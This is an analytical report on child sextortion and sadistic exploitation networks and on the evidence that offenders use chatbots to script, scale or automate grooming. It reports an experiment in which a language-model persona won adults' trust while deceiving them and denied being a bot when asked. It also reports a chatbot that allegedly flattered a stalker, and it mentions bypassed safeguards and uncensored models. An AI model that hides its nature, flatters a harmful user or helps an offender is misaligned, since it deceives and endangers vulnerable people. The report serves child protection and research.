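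Sadistic groups have a different motive from that of most older abuse. Thorn's *Advancing Response to Sadistic Online Exploitation in Networked Youth Environments* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 police officers, clinicians and other specialists in eight countries. It concludes that earlier sadistic offenders were mainly older men with a sexual motive, whereas the newer groups consist largely of teenagers and young adults who want status and acceptance. The interviewees' impressions agree with what investigators have found in 764, but they cannot show how common each motive is because the interviewees see the worst cases.

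Sextortion can start the same way whatever the offender's motive. Kathryn Rifenbark, a director at NCMEC, said in the Irish Examiner's *Cases of 'sadistic' online sexual exploitation of children surges globally, experts warn* that offenders motivated by cruelty often begin by asking for nude pictures, then use them to make the child self-harm or hurt others. A parent who discovers a demand for a second picture can't yet tell which kind of offender is making it, so the safest course is to get help then rather than wait for the next demand.

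### What AI-made pictures changed

A blackmailer used to need a sexual picture of the child, or at least a plausible lie about having one. Now, as Coffren told the Senate, an offender can take an innocent photo from social media and use AI to make a sexually explicit fake. McNulty said that offenders were contacting children who had never spoken to them or sent them anything.

Offenders can use AI to forge a nude image of a child who has never sent one. "Never send nudes" is still good advice, but it no longer keeps a child safe from sextortion, and a child who has followed it may be badly unprepared. A forgery also makes denial harder because it shows the child's real face. Offenders still have to reach the child and frighten them into obeying.

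The use of false pictures is not new either. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 13% of victims said the blackmailer had used AI to make a fake nude of them, but 23% said the blackmailer had passed off a picture of someone else as a picture of them. These proportions may have changed since then as image tools have spread. Among the Australian victims, 41% said that someone had digitally manipulated the material, but they were not asked specifically about AI and could have been thinking of ordinary photo editing.

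NCMEC's own count is much smaller. In the first half of 2025, it received 75 reports from the public in which an offender had used generative AI as part of financial sextortion. It received 23,593 reports of financial sextortion in the same period, but that total includes reports from companies, which submit most sextortion reports, so dividing one figure by the other would not give the share of cases that involved AI.

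A family may also leave AI out of its report, because a frightened child may say only that someone has a nude picture, particularly if the child also sent a real one. Many victims never report. In Thorn's survey, 14% had gone to the police and 16% had told nobody. Some people may blame AI for a picture edited by hand, but those mistakes are unlikely to offset the missing cases. The 75 reports prove that this happens and set a rough minimum, but they can't show how often.

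A later Australian survey suggests that AI-made pictures are not rare in related kinds of abuse. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey, which 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 answered in March and April 2026. Among those who said someone had shared sexual images of them without consent, 26% said AI was involved. Because this group was small, the true figure could plausibly be from 17% to 35%. The figure is for image sharing, which may happen without blackmail.

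Cubitt and colleagues think they probably undercounted cases involving AI. A teenager will usually know whether a picture of them is real, but may not know that the offender's face or voice was altered with AI. The researchers counted every "I don't know" answer as a case without AI.

### The work each kind takes

Sextortion for images depends heavily on conversation. A stranger has to win a child's trust and later keep the child frightened, sometimes for months, while remembering what they have told the child about themselves. An ex-partner can skip most of this because they already know the child and may have the pictures.

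Financial sextortion requires shorter conversations with many more people. If the Australian figures are typical, fewer than one victim in ten sends anything of value, and most who do send little, so the income depends on reaching many boys. An offender in another country also has to write convincingly as a local teenager, which takes more than knowing the language.

Of the 60 victims in Thorn's survey who faced a demand for money, 79% said the blackmailer wanted it through a payment app, and about a fifth each mentioned gift cards and cryptocurrency. Offenders with better-written messages still need an account to receive the payment, and that account can give investigators a lead even when the conversation has disappeared. The US Treasury's financial crimes office issued a notice about financial sextortion in September 2025. Coffren cites it as one of several official warnings urging police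 or financial institutions to detect and disrupt the crime.

Sadistic exploitation doesn't depend on payment, but it takes far more attention to each child. Several offenders may threaten a child at once, and some watch over live video and react to what she does. Writing messages is only a small part of that work. An offender who wants the group's admiration may also prefer to talk to the child himself, because he would have less to boast about if a chatbot did it.

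## How offenders have used chatbots

Offenders can hand parts of this work to a chatbot in four ways, and news stories tend to call all of them "AI grooming". They are worth separating because the evidence is stronger for some than for others, and most of it concerns adults.

In scripting, the model drafts and a person sends. The draft may be a message, a false profile or advice on how to proceed, and the offender decides whether to use it. In scaling, a chatbot lets one person run more conversations or work in more languages, though that person still sends the messages. In automation, the model talks to the target itself, and nobody approves each reply. A chatbot can also encourage the offender. Nothing it writes then reaches the target, but its replies approve of what the offender is doing or urge him to go on. (This is not the encouragement of self-harm that British law punishes.)

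Scripting and scaling often occur together. An offender who asks a chatbot for one message in Polish is scripting. If that help also lets him keep up twenty conversations he couldn't otherwise manage, he is scaling too. Automation is a larger change because the child may be the first person to read a message.

| Use | Evidence with children | Evidence with adults only | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
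| Scripting | Requests for grooming guidance; an apparently AI-written plan in one Texas case | Scam workers drafting messages every day | Chatbot-written threats in sextortion |
| Scaling | Machine translation in one British case, with no chatbot mentioned | Scam workers translating routinely and, less often, answering several people at once | Sextortion groups doing the same |
| Automation | None described here | Bots that impersonated a woman to strangers; a seven-day experiment | Grooming or scams that a model runs from start to finish |
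| Encouraging the offender | None described here | One stalking case | The same effect on someone who is abusing a child |

No case described here links a chatbot to a minor's coerced self-harm. In her testimony, Coffren discussed AI at length and quoted real conversations in which offenders demand self-harm, but she didn't connect the two.

The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that offenders don't use chatbots this way. A message copied out of a chatbot looks like any other message, so neither the child nor the platform that reports the conversation can tell where it came from. An investigator would have to search the offender's devices or obtain records from the chatbot's provider, and has little need to do so once abuse images found on a seized phone support a charge. Such cases may also be rare, since members of these networks can already learn from written manuals and one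 another.

### Scripting

NCMEC has listed requests for grooming guidance, which is the broadest sign that offenders seek this kind of help with children, but Coffren gave no count of them. Her total of 440,419 AI-related reports for the first half of 2025 can't be used instead, because she attributed part of its steep rise to a few AI companies that screen for known abuse images. She also didn't say how often a chatbot gave the guidance. A company can report a request that its model declined, so a report may be evidence only of what the user wanted.

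In December 2025, police in Mesquite, Texas, arrested a 32-year-old teacher and volleyball coach on a charge of child grooming. Detectives had found a plan on his iPad for manipulating a girl or woman. CBS News' *Affidavit reveals AI-generated plan in alleged grooming case* describes the plan as AI-generated, while FOX 4's *Former Mesquite coach used AI for step-by-step child grooming plan, police say* reports only that it "appeared to be". Mesquite police had never seen AI used in this way, according to CBS News' *Mesquite teacher and coach's arrest raises alarms about AI use*.

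These remain accusations. News outlets appear not to have reported an indictment, plea or trial since the arrest, and early reports disagree about whether the girl was 16 or 17.

Neither outlet reports which program produced the document, when the coach obtained it, what he had asked for or whether he followed it, and neither says that it named the girl. By her account, he had known her since 2023, gave her a place on his team in 2024, and began sending her sexual messages in 2025. She told police that she complied partly out of fear, because he talked about killing people and carried a concealed gun. If her account is right, much of his power over her came from his position and his gun, which did not depend on a chatbot.

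The case came to light when the girl's mother found the messages on her daughter's devices and went to the police. Detectives discovered the plan only later, with a search warrant. This is useful for anyone who works with children to know, because a parent looking for signs of AI would have found none but could still have read the messages.

Other offenders want technical help. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, saw people on dark-web forums discussing using mainstream chatbots for help with image generators (*Harm without limits*, 2026). The advice is about software rather than children, but an offender can use the resulting pictures for blackmail. This evidence comes from what offenders told one another, so some of it may be boasting.

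None of this includes a message to a child that a chatbot is known to have written. Such messages very probably exist, since chatbots are routinely used to draft text, but the evidence for this comes mainly from scammers who target adults.

### Scaling

Offenders were working across languages without chatbots. *SOC Online*, an assessment by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes a London IT worker who posed as a teenage boy, targeted thousands of children around the world, some as young as six, and coerced them into sexual acts on camera. On his devices, investigators found 204 Google Translate entries he had used to translate sexual instructions from English into Russian and Polish. He pleaded guilty to 41 charges and received a 25-year sentence, including seven years under supervision after release.

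The agency mentions no chatbot in his case. He apparently needed only a free translation program to make his demands of children in two more languages. A chatbot can also translate, and it can suggest replies that fit the conversation so far. The National Crime Agency warns that AI translation and automation are lowering language barriers and widening the pool of victims, but its warning is about organised crime in general and its example is fraud.

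Chatbots' role in scaling is also easiest to see in fraud against adults. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts, and most fitted it into their existing methods. Some also pasted in a target's messages and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation as an invented investment expert. One operation drew people into group chats where the scammers wrote the messages of half a dozen members discussing their investments.

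OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia whose members combined fake romances with investment, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. They, too, used ChatGPT to write and translate messages. Judging from their own communications, they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, which isn't a huge number for an organized group. OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations each worker handled or how many they could have managed without ChatGPT. The company also sees only the accounts it catches on its own service.

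*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from romance-scam operations in Southeast Asia. Most had been low-level scammers, and most of those were trafficking survivors whom criminal groups had forced to work. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work.

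At least three-quarters of the 34 described using language tools of this kind to polish their tone, translate, or draft a reply from the victim's earlier messages. Fewer than 35% described trials of greater automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Workers were therefore routinely using the tools to work in more languages, but only experimenting with using them to run more conversations. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the 34 may not be typical of the thousands of people in this trade, although answers that all of them gave are hard to dismiss.

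Much financial sextortion is organized in a similar way, and both crimes have been linked to Nigeria. At least one sextortion group has very likely tried the same tools. But the Nigerian operations that OpenAI described were investment frauds, and neither of its reports mentions sextortion or children.

A romance scam needs weeks of attentive conversation, which gives a model plenty to write. A blackmailer who moves from first contact to threats within an hour needs much less text and may reuse most of it with each boy. A chatbot might help him most at the start, when he has to pass as a local teenager.

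### Automation

The clearest criminal case of automation had an adult target. Between about September 2023 and July 2024, a Massachusetts man created at least three chatbots in a woman's name, on two platforms. He supplied them with her personal and professional details, so that a stranger who asked where she lived could receive her real address and an invitation to come over. These facts come from the U.S. District Court, District of Massachusetts' *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which he accepted when he pleaded guilty. The journalist Jason Koebler reported that the woman was a professor.

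A judge sentenced the man to nine years in prison for cyberstalking and possessing child abuse images (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years*, 2025). He had been harassing women since 2008, long before he could have used a chatbot to do so.

The case fits the definition of automation only loosely. The bots held sexual conversations with strangers and directed them to the woman, who need not have talked to the bots herself. Some strangers did write to her and demand sexual pictures under threat, but those demands are not evidence of what the chatbots did. According to the agreed facts, the demands stemmed from altered photographs and personal details that the man had posted on a website.

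Two of his other victims were minors when he first targeted them, one about 15 and the other 17. He approached both through accounts under false names and published doctored sexual pictures of the younger girl. All the impersonating chatbots described in the agreed facts used the professor's name.

This kind of impersonation could also target a minor. If strangers start contacting a pupil and seem to know things about her that they shouldn't, it is worth checking for a chatbot character in her name as well as fake profiles.

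When Gressel and colleagues published their study, scams run entirely by a model were still a prediction. They had heard of models making the first contact with victims, but not of one handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were cheaper than the model. The gangs also reserved the last stage, when they take the victim's money, for senior staff who could respond to doubts and resistance.

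The researchers nevertheless expect full automation and say the evidence points towards its "inevitability". They have good reasons. In one division of about 300 people that they mapped in detail, 87% worked on first contact and trust-building, which consist mostly of scripted text. Replacing these workers with a model would also remove the risk that they escape from the compound or that police find them there in a raid. As prices fall, the cost argument against automation will weaken. But interviews about current practice can't show that full automation is inevitable. The network that OpenAI described in July 2026 still relied on people to operate its false identities, although a group that had automated everything might well run a model where OpenAI couldn't see it.

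A teenager in 764 who abuses children has no paid staff for a chatbot to replace, and he may want to talk to victims himself. A financial sextortion group has more to gain from automation, but it would still need people to collect the money.

### What an experiment with adults found

It would be unethical to test whether a model can win a child's trust under a false identity, so the nearest evidence comes from an experiment with adults. Gressel and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to study a week-long relationship in which people didn't know they were writing to a language model.

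Volunteers signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. Each texted two partners over WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each conversation. They believed that both partners were human, but one was a program built on two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a plan for building trust that the researchers had adapted from scammers' manuals, and both kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

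Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. In questionnaires about trust and connection, participants rated the program higher than the human partner overall (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear in fewer than one study in a hundred if there were no difference). The result was clearest for emotional trust. They also rated the program higher on reliability, but chance could more easily explain that gap (p = 0.076). Participants sent the program 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

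More participants also followed the program's recommendation. Ten (46%) installed the app it recommended, compared with four (18%) for the human partner, though the study had only 22 participants.

The human partners were a fairly weak comparison because they were university staff with six hours of training who took part as one of their regular work duties. The researchers acknowledge that a practised offender who badly wanted something from the conversation might have done better. The human also offered a puzzle game while the program offered a productivity tool, so some of the gap may reflect which app people preferred. Gressel and colleagues conclude that models "may match humans" in building emotional trust, which is more cautious than their headline result and probably a better summary.

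When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a program, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked it out. Guessing would have produced only about 11 correct answers, so the conversations probably contained real clues, though the researchers attributed the result to hindsight. Some participants had noticed oddities during the week but accepted an excuse for them because they believed they were talking to a person. Teaching teenagers that a new online friend might be a program could therefore help them take such oddities seriously, though they would have a harder task than the participants, who had two partners to compare.

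Asking an online friend whether they are a chatbot is not a reliable way to find out. Gressel and colleagues had models from three companies play characters the researchers had invented, then asked each model five direct questions, such as whether it was a bot. They asked each question 20 times per model, and none of the answers disclosed that the character was an AI.

It's doubtful how far this applies to children. The participants were adults, mostly with university degrees, and they had agreed to keep talking every day. A child can stop replying, so the experiment can't show whether a program could hold a child's attention. Installing a free app is also a very small favour. Someone who agrees to that might still refuse to send a sexual picture, and would be far more likely to refuse to injure themselves.

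The study also involved no threats, so it is relevant to grooming, where the offender needs trust, but hardly at all to coercion, which relies largely on fear.

Children could be easier or harder to deceive. A lonely 13-year-old may trust an attentive stranger sooner than a graduate student would. But many teenagers get to know people online through games or voice chat, and this program could only send text. Newer models have since replaced the two in the experiment. They may be better at conversation or more likely to refuse such a role, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current chatbot would achieve, even with adults.

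### When a chatbot encourages the offender

In late 2025, federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh charged a man with stalking and threatening 11 women in several states. He had called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast, where he also threatened women. Prosecutors alleged that ChatGPT encouraged him to continue the podcast and told him he might meet his future wife at a gym (Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says*). Several Pittsburgh gyms had banned him the previous year for harassing women.

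Much of this is his own account of what ChatGPT told him, given on a podcast that he hoped would make money. Court Watch doesn't report that prosecutors had copies of the conversations, or that he had told ChatGPT about the bans. Whether he had told it matters because a gym is a sensible suggestion for most people who want to meet someone, and alarming only if you know what this man had been doing in gyms.

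He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking* (2026)), and a local television station reported that October that he had been sentenced to years in prison (WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026)). The plea establishes that he stalked the women, but not how much the chatbot contributed.

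His lawyer offered mental illness as another explanation. According to TribLive, he told the court that his client had been severely ill at the time, with a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and three hospital stays that autumn. Illness could account for the stalking without ChatGPT, but it could also have made him more open to a program that kept agreeing with him. OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its models was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. Both explanations could be true, and the public evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

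The same thing could happen with someone who is abusing a child. An adult who thinks of his contact with a 14-year-old as a love affair might describe it that way to a chatbot, and receive sympathy if the model failed to recognise the abuse. This is conjecture, and such sympathy seems likelier to matter to an offender acting alone than to a member of 764, who already has a group encouraging him.

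### Chatbots that play a child

The Internet Watch Foundation found companion chatbots modelled as children on the open web. The service offering them invited users to act out specific abuse scenarios. Coffren also gives no count for sexual role-play in which a chatbot acts as a child.

*AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025) states that the foundation's analysts confirmed 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on one such site between 1 June and 7 August 2025. Of these, 94% were in the least severe of Britain's three legal categories and showed children aged 11 to 13. One report concerned a child who appeared to be between 7 and 10. Data attached to the images showed that someone had deliberately instructed an AI to produce illegal content. The foundation has no legal power to test whether the site's own chatbots made the images.

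Seventeen reports from a single site can't show how common these characters are. The foundation deals with imagery, so its count covers sites where illegal pictures appear and leaves out characters that only produce text, which could be far more numerous.

Sites that offer role-play with invented characters may harm real children, even though no child takes part in the chat. Analysts later found chatbot pages that displayed illegal images of confirmed abuse victims. The Internet Watch Foundation is also concerned that the role-play makes abuse seem normal and gives offenders an outlet for acting on their sexual thoughts about children, but it did not measure any effect on what users go on to do.

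Such conversations on an adult's device are a serious reason to ask which children that person has access to, but they don't show that he has approached one. Investigators could waste time looking for a victim who doesn't exist if they treat the role-play as grooming, but they may never check his messages to real children if they dismiss it as fantasy.

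## Whether chatbots make the abuse worse

Some offenders use chatbots, but that alone does not show that children are worse off. A blackmailer who drafts a threat with a chatbot might have written one just as frightening by himself. Uplift is the extra harm that a tool enables an offender to do. An offender without a chatbot still has a search engine, a free translation program, the network's written manuals and other members to ask, so a chatbot makes a difference only if it improves on all of those.

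Organizations use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organization RAND counts any improvement in what people can do with AI, while Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) counts only help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has occasionally used the word for the difference between successive versions of a model. Under that last usage, a company could truthfully report little uplift from a new model even if the old one already helped offenders a great deal.

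*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which deals with computer crime, separates three ways an offender can gain: launching more attacks, succeeding more often, and taking on more valuable or better defended victims. For crimes against children, this would mean contacting more children, trapping a larger share of them, and reaching those he previously couldn't because they were wary or spoke another language. An offender might also do worse things to a child he already controls, which wouldn't show up in a count of victims.

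The argument that chatbots make the abuse worse goes roughly like this:

1. Time, skill or language limits how many children an offender can reach.
2. Chatbots lift that limit.
3. Offenders can get this help despite the safeguards on chatbots.
4. They will use it.
5. So more children are harmed.

If any of the first four statements is false, the argument fails, although more children might still come to harm for some other reason.

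### What holds offenders back now

The best evidence that time limits offenders comes from romance scams against adults. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers drop people early if they reply rarely, keep having doubts or have little money, because winning someone's trust takes weeks of work. Gangs that give up possible victims to save labour would presumably keep more of them if chatbots did the work. Financial sextortion is much faster, but a blackmailer who sends one boy dozens of messages in an hour still has less attention for other victims.

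A single offender can reach many children without a chatbot. The National Crime Agency identified 117 girls aged 13 to 17, in several countries, who had been in contact with one British member of The Com. One of them said she met him in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so he almost certainly did not need it to approach her.

Extortion networks also seem to include many people who aren't abusing anyone. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Networks of Harm* (2025) reports Telegram groups of up to 15,000 users, but estimates that the people involved in 764 and related networks, as abusers or victims, number in the hundreds or possibly thousands. *Chasing Clout* (2024) counted about 12,000 accounts across 78 extortion groups. Neither source counts idle members, and an account may belong to a victim, a police officer or someone with several accounts. Still,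 the gap between the size of these groups and the estimated number of people involved suggests that many users only watch.

If so, the networks do not lack people, and something else must be keeping the watchers from taking part. Some may be afraid of arrest or unwilling to hurt a child, and help with writing would not change that. Others may want to take part but not know how. A chatbot could matter most for them, by helping them start to commit abuse, although the networks already have instructions for beginners.

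### What a chatbot adds to a manual

Europol (2026) reported, after an operation against The Com in June and July, that groups within it write manuals that teach members to groom and extort minors. Neves (2026) writes in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that one guide covering both grooming and extortion has circulated for years. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that scam workers similarly received scripted dialogues they only had to copy and paste.

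Unlike a manual, which gives every reader the same advice, a chatbot can suggest a reply to what a particular child has just written, in the child's own language. It should therefore be most useful to an adult abroad who has to pass as a local teenager, and least useful to a 17-year-old who already plays the same games and uses the same slang as the child. Financial sextortion groups include many such adults abroad, whereas sadistic groups consist largely of teenagers and young adults.

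The strongest official statement on the other side is in Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), which concludes that AI tools have given offenders better opportunities, "improving the quality of their grooming techniques". Europol sees police investigations across the European Union that outsiders don't, so its judgement deserves some weight. But the claim is only half a sentence at the start of a passage about fabricated abuse images, and Europol gives no case or figure about grooming to support it. It gives more detail on fraud, where gangs use AI to write scripts for call-centre workers and use voice bots to sift possible victims before a person takes over.

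Better technique may also matter less than it seems. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that members of 764 often make crude approaches to as many people as possible, hoping that a few will be especially vulnerable. If these offenders succeed mainly because they find children who are lonely or already hurting themselves, better-written messages will make little difference with those children, though they might make more with children who would have laughed at the crude ones.

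### A ceiling on the time saved

An offender can gain only so much by saving time on conversation. If conversation takes up a share *f* of the time he spends on each child, and a chatbot reduces that share to nothing, he still has to spend the remaining 1 − *f*. In the same number of hours, he can then deal with at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as many children as before. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can run when only part of it speeds up.

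The shares in this table are invented, because there is no good measurement of how offenders against children divide their time.

| Share of the work that is conversation (invented) | Children reached if conversation takes no time | Children reached if conversation takes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.3 times as many | 1.1 times as many |
| One half | 2 times as many | 1.3 times as many |
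| Nine tenths | 10 times as many | 1.8 times as many |

The last column is closer to what scam workers described, because a person who still reads and sends each draft saves only some of the time. Even if conversation took up nine tenths of the work, halving the time spent on it would not quite double the number of children an offender could target. A tenfold increase would require a chatbot to run every conversation alone, and there is no documented case of this involving children.

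In the scam division that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of staff did the conversation work, which would give a ceiling of nearly eight times in the formula. That figure is a share of staff rather than of work, and the other 13% included managers and money launderers, some of whom could perhaps handle more victims without working longer. It also comes from one operation against adults, and a sextortion group that moves from greeting to threat within an hour may divide its work very differently.

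The work left to offenders who use chatbots also differs. A group that extorts money still has to create accounts, replace those that platforms close, and collect and launder the money. A sadistic offender who watches a child over live video still has to be present during the call.

The ceiling limits only the gain from saving time. If better messages doubled the share of contacted children who fell under an offender's control, that doubling would multiply any gain from working faster. A group that had contacted nearly every boy it could find in one language might also find many more in another.

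### Whether offenders can get the help, and want it

A determined offender can probably get a chatbot's help. He can run an open-weight model on his own computer. Europol reports that criminals also offer models on the dark web that they have built without the usual restrictions or altered to remove them. Some of what he needs looks innocent, such as a translation of a friendly greeting.

Safeguards can reduce harm without stopping everyone. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that a developer estimate how long it would take to cause a given harm with its model and how many people would be willing to spend that long, then subtract the risk that would exist if the model had never been released. By this reasoning, a safeguard that takes a whole evening to bypass is likely to deter an impulsive 16-year-old acting alone more than an organized gang, which can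 bypass it once and share the result with all its workers. The teenager may go back to the manual instead, in which case the chatbot will have added nothing. How well refusals hold up in practice is a separate question.

It is less certain whether sadistic groups will take up these tools. In an article on the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) website, Neves argues that they will learn from cybercriminals. Extremists are still well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI, but the two increasingly mix. The Com contains both, and some people belong to cybercrime and violent groups at the same time. Sellers active in both settings use extremist channels to advertise AI tools for harassment, extortion and exposing people's personal details, sometimes with free access or giveaways. Because buyers don't have to build the tools themselves, a method that began with a few capable criminals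 can spread to people who couldn't have developed it.

Some of this evidence quite directly connects the people selling the tools to the people abusing children. Neves's team saw the advertisements in the channels it monitors. It also found that an earlier version of one seller's website had listed as a contact someone who ran a Com channel engaged in sextortion.

But an advertisement shows only that someone hopes to find customers. Neves gives no figures for how many people bought or used the tools, and at least one was still in development. Most of the tools described search for personal information, place hoax emergency calls or control a victim's computer, rather than talk to a child. A tool that finds a child's home address can make a threat far more believable, even if it doesn't write the threat. These products could well make coercion worse, but they are weak evidence that chatbots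 are doing the grooming.

Neves also notes that AI companies' public reports on misuse focus on cybercriminals and largely leave out their overlap with extremists. The absence of 764 from those reports is therefore only weak evidence that the group isn't misusing AI.

Many sadistic offenders want personal control, which is the main reason to doubt that they will let chatbots talk to victims for them. Daviess lists power and an interest in sadism among their motives, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue saw members of 764 post their conversations with victims to impress the group.

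This objection is stronger against full automation than against occasional help. An offender could let a chatbot help with the small talk and take over once he had some hold on the child, much as senior scammers take over from junior ones. An audience that wants extreme material may not know or care who wrote the opening messages.

### Would more children be harmed?

The number of victims might not rise in proportion to the number of conversations. A group that wrote to twice as many boys would also give platforms and children twice as many chances to report it. If it were already contacting the boys most likely to respond, the additional boys would ignore it more often. The group could also use the time it saved to employ fewer people instead of blackmailing more boys.

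Even a small increase would matter. If chatbots raised the 50,000 yearly reports of financial sextortion by a hypothetical 5%, there would be 2,500 more reports a year. Nobody could distinguish that increase from the much larger changes that new reporting laws have caused.

Counting victims may not show whether chatbots make abuse by sadistic offenders worse. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that members of 764 often seek "long-term victims", whom they coerce into more and more extreme acts. An offender who saved an hour a day by using a chatbot might spend it on a girl he already controlled, which would hurt her more without adding to the number of victims.

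The argument that chatbots make the abuse worse is fairly convincing for financial sextortion, because the work is repetitive, offenders often have to pass as teenagers from another country, and comparable scam gangs use chatbots every day. Chatbots have probably already made some of these groups more productive. The size of the effect is much less clear, because the conversations are short and people still have to collect the money.

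The argument is much weaker for sadistic groups. They appear to have plenty of members and manuals to train them, many offenders already talk like the children they target, and some want to talk to victims themselves. A chatbot would probably be more useful to a lone offender with no group to advise him. Chatbots could have almost no effect on these networks on average and still help a few people start who otherwise never would have, and even one such person can do terrible harm.

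### Why it is hard to measure

No ethical experiment could settle whether chatbots make the abuse worse, because it would have to give them to some offenders and withhold them from others. Older research doesn't help much either. For *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse* (2025), Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill reviewed studies published between January 2010 and March 2024. All 33 that met their criteria were about using AI to prevent, detect or investigate abuse, and none were about offenders using it. The reviewers thought there had been too little time to study such misuse, because reports of it only began to appear in 2023.

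Police could examine seized devices to compare offenders who used chatbots with offenders who didn't. This would be valuable, but a difference in the number of victims would not prove that chatbots caused it, because the most active offenders might also be the quickest to try new tools. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns of the same problem in workplaces, where the most motivated staff may adopt AI first and would have done better anyway.

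Trends over time also don't show whether chatbots have made the abuse worse. *Chasing Clout* reports that NCMEC received 260 tips linked to 764 in 2023 and 1,100 in part of 2024. Chatbots were spreading rapidly in those years, but so was awareness of 764, and the 2024 reporting law took effect partway through the period, so tips could have risen about as much without chatbots.

### What the AI-related reports contain

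The figure that news stories quote most often is the 1.5 million reports NCMEC received in 2025 that had some connection with generative AI. Using the categories in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, that total breaks down roughly as follows.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible abuse material that Amazon detected in AI training data | More than 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | More than 12,000 |
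| Users applying AI to an existing abuse file, without a written prompt | More than 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing a prompt to try to make abuse material | More than 30,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI in child sexual exploitation, "such as chat-based exploitation" | More than 3,000 |
| AI involved, but not enough information to know how | More than 200,000 |

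Amazon's reports contained no information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. The three rows about users making, altering or possessing images make up the more than 182,000 reports that NCMEC attributes to offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. These are serious crimes, and some of the images show real children, but a report that a user tried to generate an image is not evidence that they used a chatbot to talk to a child.

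The number of unclear reports has also changed, from more than 133,000 in NCMEC's April 2026 figure to more than 200,000 later. The later figure is probably better, because with it the categories other than Amazon's add up to about 400,000, as they should.

Only the row of 3,000 reports mentions chat, and it isn't a count of children groomed with AI. NCMEC's wording could also cover an adult who has a sexual conversation with a chatbot playing a child, or who asks a chatbot for advice, so the number of reports about a real child could be well below 3,000. The total number of cases of grooming with AI could still be well above 3,000, since some may be among the 200,000 unclear reports, and many more never reach the table because neither the child nor the platform knew that a chatbot was involved.

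### How 3,000 reports became "AI grooming"

Francis makes a much more definite claim in *How predators are using AI in gaming chatrooms to target children*, a guest article on the website of the Breck Foundation, a British charity named after a boy whose killer had groomed him online. Francis states that 3,000 of NCMEC's reports in 2025 "specifically involved AI being used to groom children through chatrooms", and gives Roblox and Fortnite as examples.

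The claim probably comes from NCMEC's category of other AI uses, since Francis has just cited the figure of more than 30,000 reports about uploaded images, which is from the same list. NCMEC gives chat as the example for this catch-all category, but its description does not mention grooming, chatrooms or either game. The category seems to have been misreported as a count of children groomed in games.

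Francis supports the claim with a quotation from NCMEC that AI can "simulate the experience of an explicit chat with a child". The words are in NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), but they most naturally describe a chatbot that plays the child for an adult user, not one that an offender uses to groom a real child.

Anyone checking the claim may also find the 3,000 reports of sadistic online exploitation, a separate count that NCMEC does not connect with AI. Confusing the two would make it seem that chatbots caused every reported case of a child being forced into self-harm.

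The article also cites the jump in AI-related reports to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. Without Amazon's reports, the total for the whole year was about 400,000, so the half-year figure almost certainly includes many detections in training data.

Francis's advice to parents is sound despite the unsound number. A gaming friend whom a child has never met but calls a best friend is worth asking about, whether or not a chatbot is involved. A charity that wants a figure for its leaflet could accurately write that NCMEC received more than 3,000 reports in 2025 about uses of AI other than images and training data, including exploitation through chat.

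## What a chatbot should refuse and what it should answer

A chatbot does harm if it writes an offender's message to a child or turns away a child who asks how to stop a blackmailer. Both requests may mention an age, a nude picture and a threat, so blocking every conversation that mentions them would stop some offenders but fail many victims. A good rule has to consider what the answer would be used for.

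### How companies make a model refuse

The developer writes a policy on what users may not do, then trains the model to refuse requests that break it. Staff prepare example requests with the answers they want, and people or other models score the model's own attempts. Further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The model then has a strong tendency to follow the policy, but it can still fail. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), points out that even developers don't know in advance how a model will answer a particular prompt.

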